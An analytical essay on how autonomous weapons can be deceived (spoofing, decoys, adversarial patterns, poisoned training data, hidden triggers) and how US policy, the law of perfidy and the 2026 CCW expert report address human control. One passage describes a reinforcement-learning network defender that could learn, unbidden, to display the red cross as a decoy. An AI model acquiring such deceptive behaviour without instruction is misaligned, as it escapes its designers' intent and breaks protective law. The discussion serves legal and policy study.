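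Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The missile-defence tests in which the engineers already knew how the decoys differed from the target would fall well short of this demanding standard, as would most of the published detectors that Tramèr examined. However, the testers decide which countermeasures are realistic, and they can't include a deception that nobody on their side has thought of.

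Software that uses AI must also be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". A weapon can be resilient to deception without detecting it. For example, if a weapon navigates by comparing the ground with a stored map and never uses satellite signals, counterfeit signals don't affect it.

The closest thing to a duty to detect deception is a rule that a weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Read broadly, the rule covers any deceived weapon, because a drone tricked into diving on a bus can't complete the intended attack on a tank. Such a weapon could obey the rule only if it detected the deception. The wording better fits a narrower reading, in which the rule applies when the weapon runs out of time, leaves its area or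 meets conditions it was not built for.

Even the narrow reading has consequences for navigation. A spoofer can lead a drone out of its permitted area while the drone's receiver still shows a position inside it, so the drone does not stop. Where spoofing is likely, designers can't reliably keep a drone within its area unless it detects false positions or navigates without satellite signals. The directive therefore gives designers a stronger reason to guard against spoofed positions than to make drones recognise decoys.

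Other provisions help a force respond once a deception has succeeded. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data. Before fielding, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and inputs. Commanders and operators also need training in the weapon's limits, including those an adversary's actions may expose.

### Senior review and human judgment

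Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense, once before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, these officials check that the test plans cover possible enemy actions and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if the expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. The text doesn't clearly require a review when the enemy changes its methods but the weapon stays the same.

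Several classes of weapon are exempt from senior review. The most important exemption covers weapons that a supervisor can stop and that defend bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attack by equipment. It probably covers automatic modes like those of Patriot and Aegis, although those systems have been involved in some of the best-documented mistakes. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's design and testing rules, but mines do not have to, because the directive does not cover them.

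The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch calls this a significant loophole, though the waiver lifts only the requirement for senior approval and leaves the separate rules on testing in force. Human Rights Watch also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. That might mean that the Pentagon was not building weapons that required it, or that officials interpreted the exemptions generously. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, legislative text in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, would amend the federal code to require reporting of waivers of the review.

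The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version didn't ban autonomous weapons or mention a "human in the loop", and the 2023 version doesn't either. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision and co-wrote the nine-country experiment on automation bias, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

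A commander might therefore exercise appropriate judgment by choosing a weapon, an area and a time, and then letting the weapon select its targets. This can be enough where few civilians are present. But it gives no protection against a dummy or a disguised lorry that appears after the launch, because the commander made these choices beforehand.

### The update due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS dates to 5 June 2026, ordered a new version of the directive. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The update must promote the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also follow the memorandum's wider policy that military AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

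The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Deception by an enemy would be one such circumstance, but the memorandum does not specify the level of performance required. It also defines "AI incident response" to include detecting adversarial attacks, but never uses the term in its published orders. A separate order calls for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days. These methods may matter more for deception than the directive's general wording.

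Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly in that time. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the existing directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive requires rigorous and realistic testing of AI in weapons but leaves the methods to other offices.

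No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), published on 2 December, describes the Pentagon's plans for a new headquarters to bring its drone programmes together by October 2027, and doesn't mention a revised directive. That is weak evidence, as the article has a different subject. The Pentagon may have issued an update without announcing it. Outsiders therefore have no reliable basis for describing any changes and can examine only the 2023 text.

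NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes the Pentagon's new edition of the American doctrine for choosing targets, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. The doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both may be accurate, since the doctrine describes the future and the official described current practice, but Directive 3000.09 would not stop the Pentagon from changing that practice. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that Senator Mark Kelly added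 a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

It is also unclear how well the Pentagon follows its own rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey doesn't show that anyone broke the directive. But the directive relies on these principles,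 and on monitoring after deployment, to catch deceptions that tests miss.

### If detection cannot be assured

No known detector works reliably against an enemy who adapts to it. In their 2021 chapter, the Sharkeys argue that the likely effects of deception are a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons. Designers can't anticipate every trick, and a successful one could cause a weapon to kill civilians or start a conflict that neither side wanted.

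People can be deceived as well. If vulnerability to deception were enough to justify a ban, it would rule out most guided missiles and many human decisions. A total ban would also remove a ship's automatic defence against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve a shot. A weapon should be judged by whether it makes harmful mistakes more often, or worse ones, than the alternative.

Copies of the same software tend to fail together, which strengthens the Sharkeys' position on that point. If 100 crews each have an independent 10 percent chance of falling for a trick, on average 10 of them will attack the wrong thing, and the chance that more than 20 do is below one in a thousand. If 100 drones run identical software and the trick has a 10 percent chance of working on that software, the average is still 10 mistaken attacks, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 drones attack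 the wrong thing. The difference is less extreme in practice, because crews share training and drones see different views. Still, an enemy who finds a trick that works can repeat it until someone changes the software. This is a good reason to prohibit large numbers of identical weapons from choosing targets among civilians, but it does not justify banning a gun that defends a ship in open water.

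A recognition model can make errors that no person would make. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini therefore want people to keep enough control to stop those errors from becoming attacks on civilians. This would work well for the school bus, provided that someone sees it, but not for a false position, a counterfeit identity or a jammed link. To deal with deception, their proposal must also require that the operator have evidence which the enemy hasn't falsified, and that the weapon hold fire if it can't reach the operator.

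A third response, found in the Pentagon's directive, is to test weapons against realistic deception and restrict their use based on the results. This has the advantage of treating a ship's gun and a drone over a city differently. But an enemy who has studied a captured copy of the weapon may deceive it far more often than the testers did, and the commander may not find out until civilians have died.

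Supporters of testing can reasonably answer that commanders rely on imperfect tests of every weapon, and that monitoring and rapid reprogramming exist to deal with surprises. That answer is acceptable when a surprise would only waste a missile. Near civilians, a force should choose limits that would still protect them if the test results were wrong, such as a short flight time, an area with no civilians within the weapon's reach, or a requirement that a person with independent evidence approve the attack.

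## Which deceptions are lawful, and who answers for the harm

Most deceptions of an autonomous weapon are lawful ruses of war. A force may degauss its ships, build plywood rocket launchers, fire chaff or shift a drone's reported position. The ICRC lists camouflage, smoke, decoys, feints and false information as examples of ruses. According to *Deception (Rules 57–65)*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, a ruse is lawful as long as it breaks no other rule of the law of war. Because this rule is customary law, it also applies to states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, such as the United States.

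### The elements of perfidy

Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Under the wording in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a deception breaks this rule only if all of the following are true:

- The deceiver invites the enemy's confidence.
- The confidence concerns legal protection. The enemy believes that the law of war protects him, or that it obliges him to protect someone else.
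- The deceiver intends to betray that confidence.
- The deception leads to an enemy's death, injury or capture.

A decoy tank draws enemy fire, and the law doesn't protect tanks from attack. If a drone wastes its munition on the decoy and a real tank then kills the drone's operators, the trick helped to kill them but is still a lawful ruse.

A false medical signal is different because the law does protect medical vehicles. An enemy who receives the signal holds fire because he believes he must. If the vehicle then opens fire and kills him, its commander has exploited the law's protection to carry out the attack. Article 37 gives other examples, such as pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. National courts have applied the same idea. The Case Matrix Network, a legal database, cites a 1972 ruling by Nigeria's Supreme Court that rebels must not pose as civilians during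 military operations.

A bomber does not commit perfidy by sending a counterfeit friendly reply that makes an air-defence battery hold fire. The battery's crew hold fire to avoid shooting their own side, and the law of war doesn't protect soldiers from their own side's fire. The CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, part of an online legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre in Estonia, reaches the same conclusion about an invented army that hacks its enemy's tracking system and swaps the symbols for the two sides. The enemy's pilots see conflicting information and suspend their attack.

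The counterfeit reply might still break Article 39, which prohibits using the enemy's flags, insignia or uniforms to assist military operations. Read narrowly, the article covers only visible objects, not codes or passwords. A broader reading adds electronic symbols that people see on a screen. A coded reply that passes between two machines seems to fall outside both readings, though the broader one might cover the friendly symbol that the reply produces on the crew's console. A bomber that transmitted an airliner's code and then killed people would be in a much worse legal position, because it would be posing as a civilian aircraft.

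The CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war* explains that destroying property by feigning protected status is not perfidy, and that the United States, unlike the ICRC, thinks the customary ban doesn't cover capture either. The exception for property will matter more as machines replace soldiers, because Article 37 doesn't apply if attackers use a fake ambulance to destroy an uncrewed missile launcher and hurt nobody.

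Article 38 can fill part of that gap. It prohibits improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and other recognised protective signs and signals, whether or not anyone is hurt. But it does not cover a tank disguised as a bus, because a bus carries no protective sign.

### The convoy case

Article 37 refers to leading an enemy "to believe" something, but an autonomous weapon has no beliefs. Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei use an invented case to examine this problem in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026).

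An AI surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation convoy, and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The software classifies the convoy as medical and recommends holding fire. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts this classification. Minutes later the convoy launches loitering munitions at the unprepared defenders, causing casualties. The vehicles were uncrewed carriers, sent to get as far forward as possible before launching.

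The convoy imitated something the law protects, people were hurt, and whoever planned the operation meant to exploit the defenders' restraint. The dispute is over whether the convoy invited the defenders' confidence, since its signal fooled only software.

On the strict reading, perfidy requires that a person be deceived. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, preferred this reading, arguing that a machine only executes its programming and can't be fooled. The strict reading stays close to the treaty's words, which is an advantage because treacherous killing is also a war crime, and criminal courts usually read the definition of a crime narrowly.

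*Scenario 15* describes a similar case. Hackers working for one state pose as an authorised medical provider, take over the wireless insulin pump of an enemy commander with diabetes, and kill him with an overdose. The pump accepts the false credentials, and nobody on the commander's side makes any judgement. Some experts think it is enough to gain the confidence of a computer system, while others think a human has to be involved.

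Under the strict reading, whether Article 37 applies may depend on human control, which is an odd result. If the software shows an operator the label "medical convoy" and the operator calls off the attack, the enemy has deceived a person and Article 37 applies. If the same signal stops a weapon that has no human in or on the loop, the article may not apply, even though the enemy did the same thing and killed the same people.

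White and colleagues defend a functional reading, on which a weapon relies on a protective signal if the signal causes it to hold back an attack. Kwik, one of the co-authors, has thus moved away from the view he preferred in 2024. White and colleagues argue that the prohibition exists to keep protective signals trustworthy, and that a fake damages this trust whether it stops a soldier or a machine. They define AI-to-AI perfidy as imitating a protected status to make an enemy's system hold back, then exploiting its restraint to harm people. The definition, which covers the convoy attack, requires that the people who design or direct the deceiving system intended this.

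The functional reading is also consistent with the treaty's wording. Article 37 concerns acts that invite "the confidence of an adversary", and the adversary is the army, not its drone. A commander who activates a weapon that spares ambulances relies on medical signals being genuine, even if the commander never sees the convoy. No court appears to have decided the point, so a cautious military lawyer would have to prepare for both readings.

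### Noise that a model reads as medical

The choice of reading may make little practical difference in the convoy case. If the convoy's codes are signals the treaties recognise, sending them breaks Article 38 anyway.

But White and colleagues also consider a convoy that broadcasts an adversarial input, which appears to be random noise but which the enemy's model classifies as "medical convoy". Article 38 probably doesn't cover the noise, because it isn't a recognised signal. On the strict reading it isn't perfidy either, because it means nothing to a person. An attacker could then exploit the protection of ambulances to kill people without breaking either article, which is the best argument for the functional reading. On that reading, the noise is perfidious if its designers meant it to produce a protected label and then exploited the result.

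An attacker's intent to abuse the law would be hard to prove, because attackers usually can't see which labels the enemy's model produces. A tank crew may add a pattern only to avoid the label "tank", and the model may happen to label it "ambulance". Kwik points out that intent is easier to establish if the attacker aimed for a protected label than if the attacker would have accepted any wrong label. Investigators would probably need the designers' records or the model they used to develop the pattern. Even then, a state could claim that its own AI system had found the pattern by trial and error and that nobody had understood what it did.

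Other false readings are harder to classify legally. Suppose an adversarial input makes a weapon detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a headquarters, so the weapon cancels its attack. The law prohibits using civilians as human shields, but there are no civilians on the roof. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not shielding, because nobody is in danger, though he accepts that lawyers could argue either side.

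### The compliance paradox

The more reliably a weapon respects protective signs, the more an enemy gains by faking them. White and colleagues call this the compliance paradox. A fake medical signal would be useless against a weapon that ignored such signals, but it gets an attacker past a weapon that always obeys them.

Soldiers face the same problem, but automation makes it worse. A machine applies a rule consistently, so an enemy can probe it and learn which signals make it hold fire. Perfidy by people also requires individuals willing to commit it, whereas an army can copy a successful trick to every vehicle in its fleet. Some writers expect machines to resist perfidy better than people because machines feel no pity for the wounded. White and colleagues accept that this view has some merit, but argue that following rules makes machines vulnerable.

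In a hypothetical example, 100 vehicles with medical signals use a road each month, and five of them are fakes. The defending army's weapons are set not to attack any vehicle with a medical signal, so all five fakes get through. Encouraged, the enemy sends 100 fakes the next month, alongside the usual 95 real ambulances. Now 100 of the 195 medical signals are false, and the defenders will be tempted to make their weapons ignore the signals. That would stop the fakes but also expose the 95 real ambulances to attack.

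The law does not allow the defenders to do this. Under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. White and colleagues argue that the law must treat the fakes as perfidy, because otherwise states would have a strong incentive to build weapons that disregard protective signals.

This is a good reason to adopt the functional reading, but it doesn't remove the paradox. Classifying a fake ambulance as perfidy doesn't reduce what an enemy gains from using one. It deters only an enemy who cares about the law or expects punishment, and prosecutions for perfidy have been rare. Defenders can also check each signal against other evidence, though a real ambulance may have little time to wait.

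### A system that learns to pose as the Red Cross

In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese describe a deception that nobody plans. (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war.) Their example is software that defends a military computer network. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and comes to favour those that bring it closer to a goal. The goal here is to have as few successful intrusions as possible.

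The software can already create decoy systems, a normal defensive technique. Its data may show that attackers rarely target the ICRC's networks. If a decoy that displays the red cross reduces the number of attacks, training will favour that decoy, although no engineer asked for or thought of it. Kwik and Wiese argue that current techniques make this feasible, but they do not report that it has happened.

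The software would still break Article 38, because improper use of the emblem is a violation even if it is unintended and deceives nobody. It wouldn't commit perfidy, which requires intent and harm to an enemy. Posing as an ordinary civilian network would probably be lawful as long as the software only defended itself. Lawyers disagree about what counts as a protective sign in a computer network, where a program can imitate the ICRC's internet address or domain name without displaying a red cross.

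Armed drones could learn the same trick. If engineers train drones in a simulation where enemy weapons don't attack anything that sends a medical signal, the training will reward drones for sending one. White and colleagues leave open how the law should treat perfidy that emerges without clear human intent. Accusing the engineers of perfidy would be harsh if they had no reason to expect the behaviour. But if they discover it in testing and leave it in place, they have chosen to use it and are in nearly the same position as someone who programmed it deliberately.

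Kwik and Wiese suggest that engineers use further training to put certain signs and addresses off limits. That should work for a known emblem, but no list could include every noise pattern that an enemy's model might classify as medical. They also recommend signs that are hard to forge. The ICRC has developed an Authenticated Digital Emblem, which uses digital certificates to confirm that a system is protected, and has tested it at a NATO cyber-defence exercise. A similar sign for vehicles would make the convoy's trick much harder. But an enemy might capture an ambulance with its certificate, and weapons would also have to spare ambulances that had no certificate.

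### When a countermeasure is an attack

Some deceptions divert a weapon to hit something else, rather than stopping it from firing. The law's strictest duties, such as verifying the target, fall on the attacker, who is normally whoever launched the weapon. If a deception makes a bomb miss, the bomb is still part of the attack by the side that dropped it.

In a 2024 article, Kwik considers whether the deceiver can become the attacker instead. The sunglasses in the article's title carry a pattern that makes an AI system misclassify the person wearing them. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Lawyers now widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if its effects are violent, even though computer code, like sunglasses, isn't violent in itself. Kwik applies the same approach to deception, which he counts as an attack if the deceiver intends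 it to cause death, injury or damage, or can reasonably foresee that it will.

Suppose a drone is flying towards an army base, and the defenders have covered their vehicles with a pattern that prevents its recognition model from detecting them. The drone finds no target and eventually crashes. Kwik would not normally count this as an attack, because the pattern makes the weapon less violent. The answer is less certain if the defenders use smoke or another method that only makes the drone less accurate. They don't know what it will hit, and whether they should foresee civilian deaths depends on whether the base is in a desert or a crowded town.

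In the second case, the defenders spoof the drone's position so that it dives into an empty field. They have more control over where it lands, but they don't expect to hurt anyone. The spoofing could technically count as an attack because it damages enemy equipment. That would make little difference, because the drone is a lawful target and no civilians are nearby.

In the third case, they steer the drone into a village. If they do so to kill the villagers, they have deliberately attacked civilians, even though the enemy built, armed and launched the drone. If they are aiming at an enemy headquarters there, they are still the attackers and must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

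The case is difficult when the defenders want only to save their base but know that the false position will probably bring the drone down on the village. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts, gives the deceiver the attacker's duties if the deceiver chooses the target or wants the weapon to strike indiscriminately. If the deceiver only foresees indiscriminate strikes, the manual appears to leave those duties with the weapon's user. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, similarly says that defenders do not become attackers when they "parry", meaning that they turn violence away from its intended object without taking over the weapon to use it. On this view, the frigate whose chaff diverted two Exocets towards the *Atlantic Conveyor* was parrying.

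Kwik goes further and argues that the deceiver has the attacker's duties whenever the harm is reasonably foreseeable. He reasons that people can't see many adversarial inputs, so even a careful user may notice nothing until the weapon has struck. If the deceiver had no duty to consider the villagers, nobody in a position to protect them would have one.

Kwik's test complicates air defence. Defenders who spoof drones heading for a city know that some will fall on houses. If this makes the defenders the attackers, they have to judge whether the expected harm is excessive, even though the drones might have killed more people if left alone. Some precautions would be reasonable, such as starting to spoof while the drones are still over farmland. But the rule on excessive harm compares civilian losses with military advantage, so it is awkward to apply to a choice between two groups of civilians.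 Kwik mentions the false reports that Britain sent to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Applied strictly, his test might mean that Britain attacked its own residents.

The test works better when soldiers deliberately endanger bystanders. Suppose they alter a lorry that civilians are driving so that enemy drones will misidentify it as a missile launcher. The soldiers can foresee that the drivers may die, so it would be strange to treat the soldiers as merely using camouflage. Kwik describes a fighter at a market who hands out bags printed with a pattern that makes an automatic gun fire at the villagers carrying them.

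Kwik thinks poisoning training data long before a weapon enters service is less likely to count as an attack, because the enemy can't know where the weapon will be used. A hidden trigger is more likely to count, because the enemy chooses when and where to show it to the weapon. That control also makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was an accident.

### Duties that stay with the weapon's user

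Even if the deceiver becomes the attacker, the weapon's user must take constant care to spare civilians. Kwik takes this to include monitoring the weapon, intervening if it becomes dangerous, and making it resistant to deception in general. If the deceiver does not become the attacker, the user keeps all the attacker's duties, including verifying targets.

The weapon's user is responsible only for deceptions that it could have foreseen and identified. An army that trained its model on unchecked pictures from the internet has a weaker excuse than one whose enemy planted a hidden trigger despite careful security. The deceiver always has some duties too. It may not use a trick that will obviously make a weapon fire into a crowded street. But if the trick is not an attack, the deceiver does not have to calculate whether less obvious harm would be excessive.

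Both sides may still deny responsibility. The Oslo Manual accepts that when two parties are contesting control of a weapon, it may be impossible to hold either responsible. The user normally has the weapon's data and may be the only party able to find out what went wrong. Kwik therefore wants users to keep proper records and examine their weapons afterwards, though users have a reason not to publish findings that count against them.

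### Tanks that look like buses

Suppose an army gives tanks the heat signature and outline of buses. If a tank fires while disguised and kills enemy soldiers, the army has feigned civilian status. This is perfidy if the disguise deceived a person or if the functional reading is correct. If the tanks only use the disguise to escape, Article 37 doesn't apply, because they haven't killed, injured or captured anyone. Article 44 separately requires soldiers to distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack, with some exceptions. The disguise may therefore be lawful for a tank that is retreating or parked.

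As the Sharkeys warned, the other side may then widen its weapons' target profile to include the disguised tanks. If 1,000 real buses use the same roads, a profile that matches all 20 tanks by their heat and outline will also match the buses, and fewer than 2 percent of the matches will be tanks. The Protocol requires an attacker in doubt to presume that an object normally used by civilians is not serving the military. An army that knowingly let its weapons attack everything matching that profile would be attacking indiscriminately.

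With a trained recognition model, the target profile can widen to include some buses without anyone choosing to attack them. Engineers collect pictures of the disguised tanks, label them "tank" and retrain the model. Because the tanks are disguised as buses, the model may learn to treat some features of buses as evidence of a tank. Real buses then get higher tank scores, and a few may cross the threshold for an attack. The engineers will notice only if they test the new model on enough pictures of buses.

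The army that disguised its tanks would probably not be responsible for a bus that such a weapon hit months later. Its soldiers could not have foreseen that strike, and the other side chose how to retrain its model. The weapon's user still has the duty to protect the bus.

White and colleagues warn that states may come to disregard protective signals, but they name no army that has done so. Profiles that were broad for other reasons have already led to deaths, as when a Patriot battery shot down a returning British Tornado that fitted its description of an anti-radiation missile.

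Engineers can respond to the disguise without endangering buses by adding a condition that real buses don't meet, such as the ground vibration of a vehicle several times as heavy. They can also have the weapon hold fire until someone with independent evidence has checked the vehicle. Either method will let some disguised tanks escape, and a commander who is losing soldiers to those tanks will be under pressure to accept the wider profile instead.

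## What governments demand and have agreed on human control

An international rule on human control could limit what a commander under that kind of pressure may do, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have mostly discussed such a rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* points out.

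Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days to draft "elements of an instrument", paragraphs that could later become a treaty or something weaker. They adopted their report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026, though the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th. The report is not binding. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it among the meeting's documents, but the quotations below come from an earlier full draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. Automatic UN transcripts of the September meetings show many of the later changes, but not the final wording of every paragraph.

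### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The draft's central phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Pakistan's delegate said that judgement determines what the law requires, and control puts that judgement into effect. For example, a commander uses judgement to decide that an attack on a radar would be lawful, and control to confine the drone to the area around the radar. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount and timing of both depend on the circumstances, such as how many civilians are nearby, and the draft sets no minimum.

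Under the draft, this judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use of autonomous weapons lawful, and states should ensure it through measures that include these:

- They operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- They limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
- They prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.
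- They make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, "and/or" build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.
- They keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. Such a requirement would amount to a ban on using the weapons autonomously. The draft doesn't require supervision either. Because of the "and/or", a drone that disables itself after an hour could meet the fourth measure even if nobody can stop it before then. A commander could therefore exercise all control before activating the weapon, by choosing the target types, the area and the time.

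Earlier versions were stricter. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that in 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether this wording allowed people to exercise control indirectly in some cases, for instance before the weapon selects a target. The December draft left room for indirect control and replaced the prohibition with a statement of what "is needed".

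The experts also settled part of the definition. According to the UN transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. Read literally, this covers a ship's gun with an automatic mode, even while its crew approves every shot. He also distinguished a particular formation that military personnel have identified from a class of objects within which the weapon selects its own targets. A drone swarm sent to attack a known tank formation would apparently meet the definition only once it began to search for individual tanks.

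### Whether control can end at activation

During the last week of talks, in den Bosch proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgement". His new text added that people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from an attack's anticipated effects that the attack will comply with the law.

The UN (2026) transcript of the debate shows that several delegations cared a great deal about the word order. Israel's delegate supported the change because the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Pakistan's delegate opposed the change, saying that if "human" describes only the judgement, readers might conclude that a machine can control itself. The adopted report very probably uses the new order,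 since Türkiye's statement just before the adoption and in den Bosch's later summary both do.

Norway's objection was more practical. Its delegate said that a decision made before activation may be enough in some cases, but that Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, and so may require a fresh judgement when circumstances change. Norway wanted the text to add that people must remain able to act on such judgements while the weapon operates. Ireland had proposed similar wording.

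Singapore replied that in air defence, threats may arrive within seconds, leaving a person no realistic chance to intervene. Finland's delegate added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. She argued that an autonomous weapon may do better in this respect, because its software can still abort.

Singapore's example is sound for a missile 17 seconds from a ship, but it doesn't apply to a drone that searches a road for an hour. Finland's argument works when the software detects its mistake, but not when a deception succeeds, because once the software has mistaken a bus for a tank, nothing triggers it to abort. Pakistan's delegate drew the most important distinction here when he said that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is the ability to act. A commander may have been careful before launching a drone and still have no means of stopping it once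 an enemy has misled it. If armies make their only judgement before activation, an enemy can also wait until afterwards to produce the false signal.

Much of the opposition was to "constant direct human control", which Norway and Pakistan both said they were not asking for. Requiring a person to approve each attack would not amount to constant control, because the person is needed at one moment, not throughout the flight. But delegations that accept autonomous weapons at all could hardly support such a requirement, and the ICRC did not ask for it. Its delegate said the law of war requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

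Before the report was adopted, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that a weapon may perform functions such as navigation and self-protection autonomously, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. Because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it did not want the report to bind it indirectly to that treaty's rules. It also wanted to protect research and industry, and said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

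The adopted report therefore almost certainly does not require a person to approve each attack. It allows supervision, and it probably allows a force to exercise all its control before activating the weapon, provided the people responsible can anticipate the weapon's effects well enough to comply with the law. Türkiye's statement doesn't bind other governments, and Norway could still argue that a change of circumstances calls for a new judgement.

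The limit on the number of attacks also divided delegations. In den Bosch's proposal dropped it. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit back. The limit is one of the more useful measures against deception, because a trick that works once on software may work every time. Suppose an enemy has disguised 20 lorries so that they always fool a certain type of drone. A group of drones with no limit may attack all 20 before anyone examines the results. If the group needs new authorisation after three attacks, a person can look at what it hit and save the other 17. The limit doesn't prevent the first three mistakes, and it helps only if someone checks the results.

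### Deception and countermeasures in the Geneva text

The December draft never mentions deception, decoys or spoofing. It mentions countermeasures once, in a paragraph that would have let states keep a small number of unlawful autonomous weapons to train with and to develop defences against them. The paragraph did not address how such weapons should withstand an enemy's tricks. In the UN (2026) transcript of 3 September, in den Bosch explains that he removed a paragraph because delegations could not agree on "shall" or "should". It was almost certainly the same paragraph, because Austria's delegate regretted losing the rules on manufacturing it contained.

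Other parts of the draft could cover deception indirectly. One provision prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. If an enemy is known to be spoofing satellite navigation near a town, a commander whose drone relies on it arguably can't anticipate where the drone will strike. The draft also calls for tests in realistic conditions, which in most wars would include decoys, and for measures against automation bias.

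The July 2026 draft went further and required the weapon's functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development. The omission of reliability matters most for deception, because a weapon that an enemy can easily mislead is hard to call reliable. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. It mentions no new language on deception.

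### The case for a treaty and the case against

By September, 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations, including a majority of the Convention's members (70), according to Human Rights Watch. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such negotiations.

Austria's delegate said that without common rules, countries would apply the law in different ways and weaken it. Panama's delegate argued that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when an attack breaks the law. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots want limits before armies come to depend on these weapons. In their joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), they also accuse some states of using the consensus rule to prevent progress.

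The ICRC wants the treaty to go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines those mines in similar words. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such an autonomous weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also thinks police forces, armed groups and criminals might obtain the weapons.

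The ICRC would limit weapons that attack objects to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus, which would be excluded because it might carry soldiers for a time and then return to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. The December draft limited use to "military objects", and the ICRC objected when a later draft dropped the restriction.

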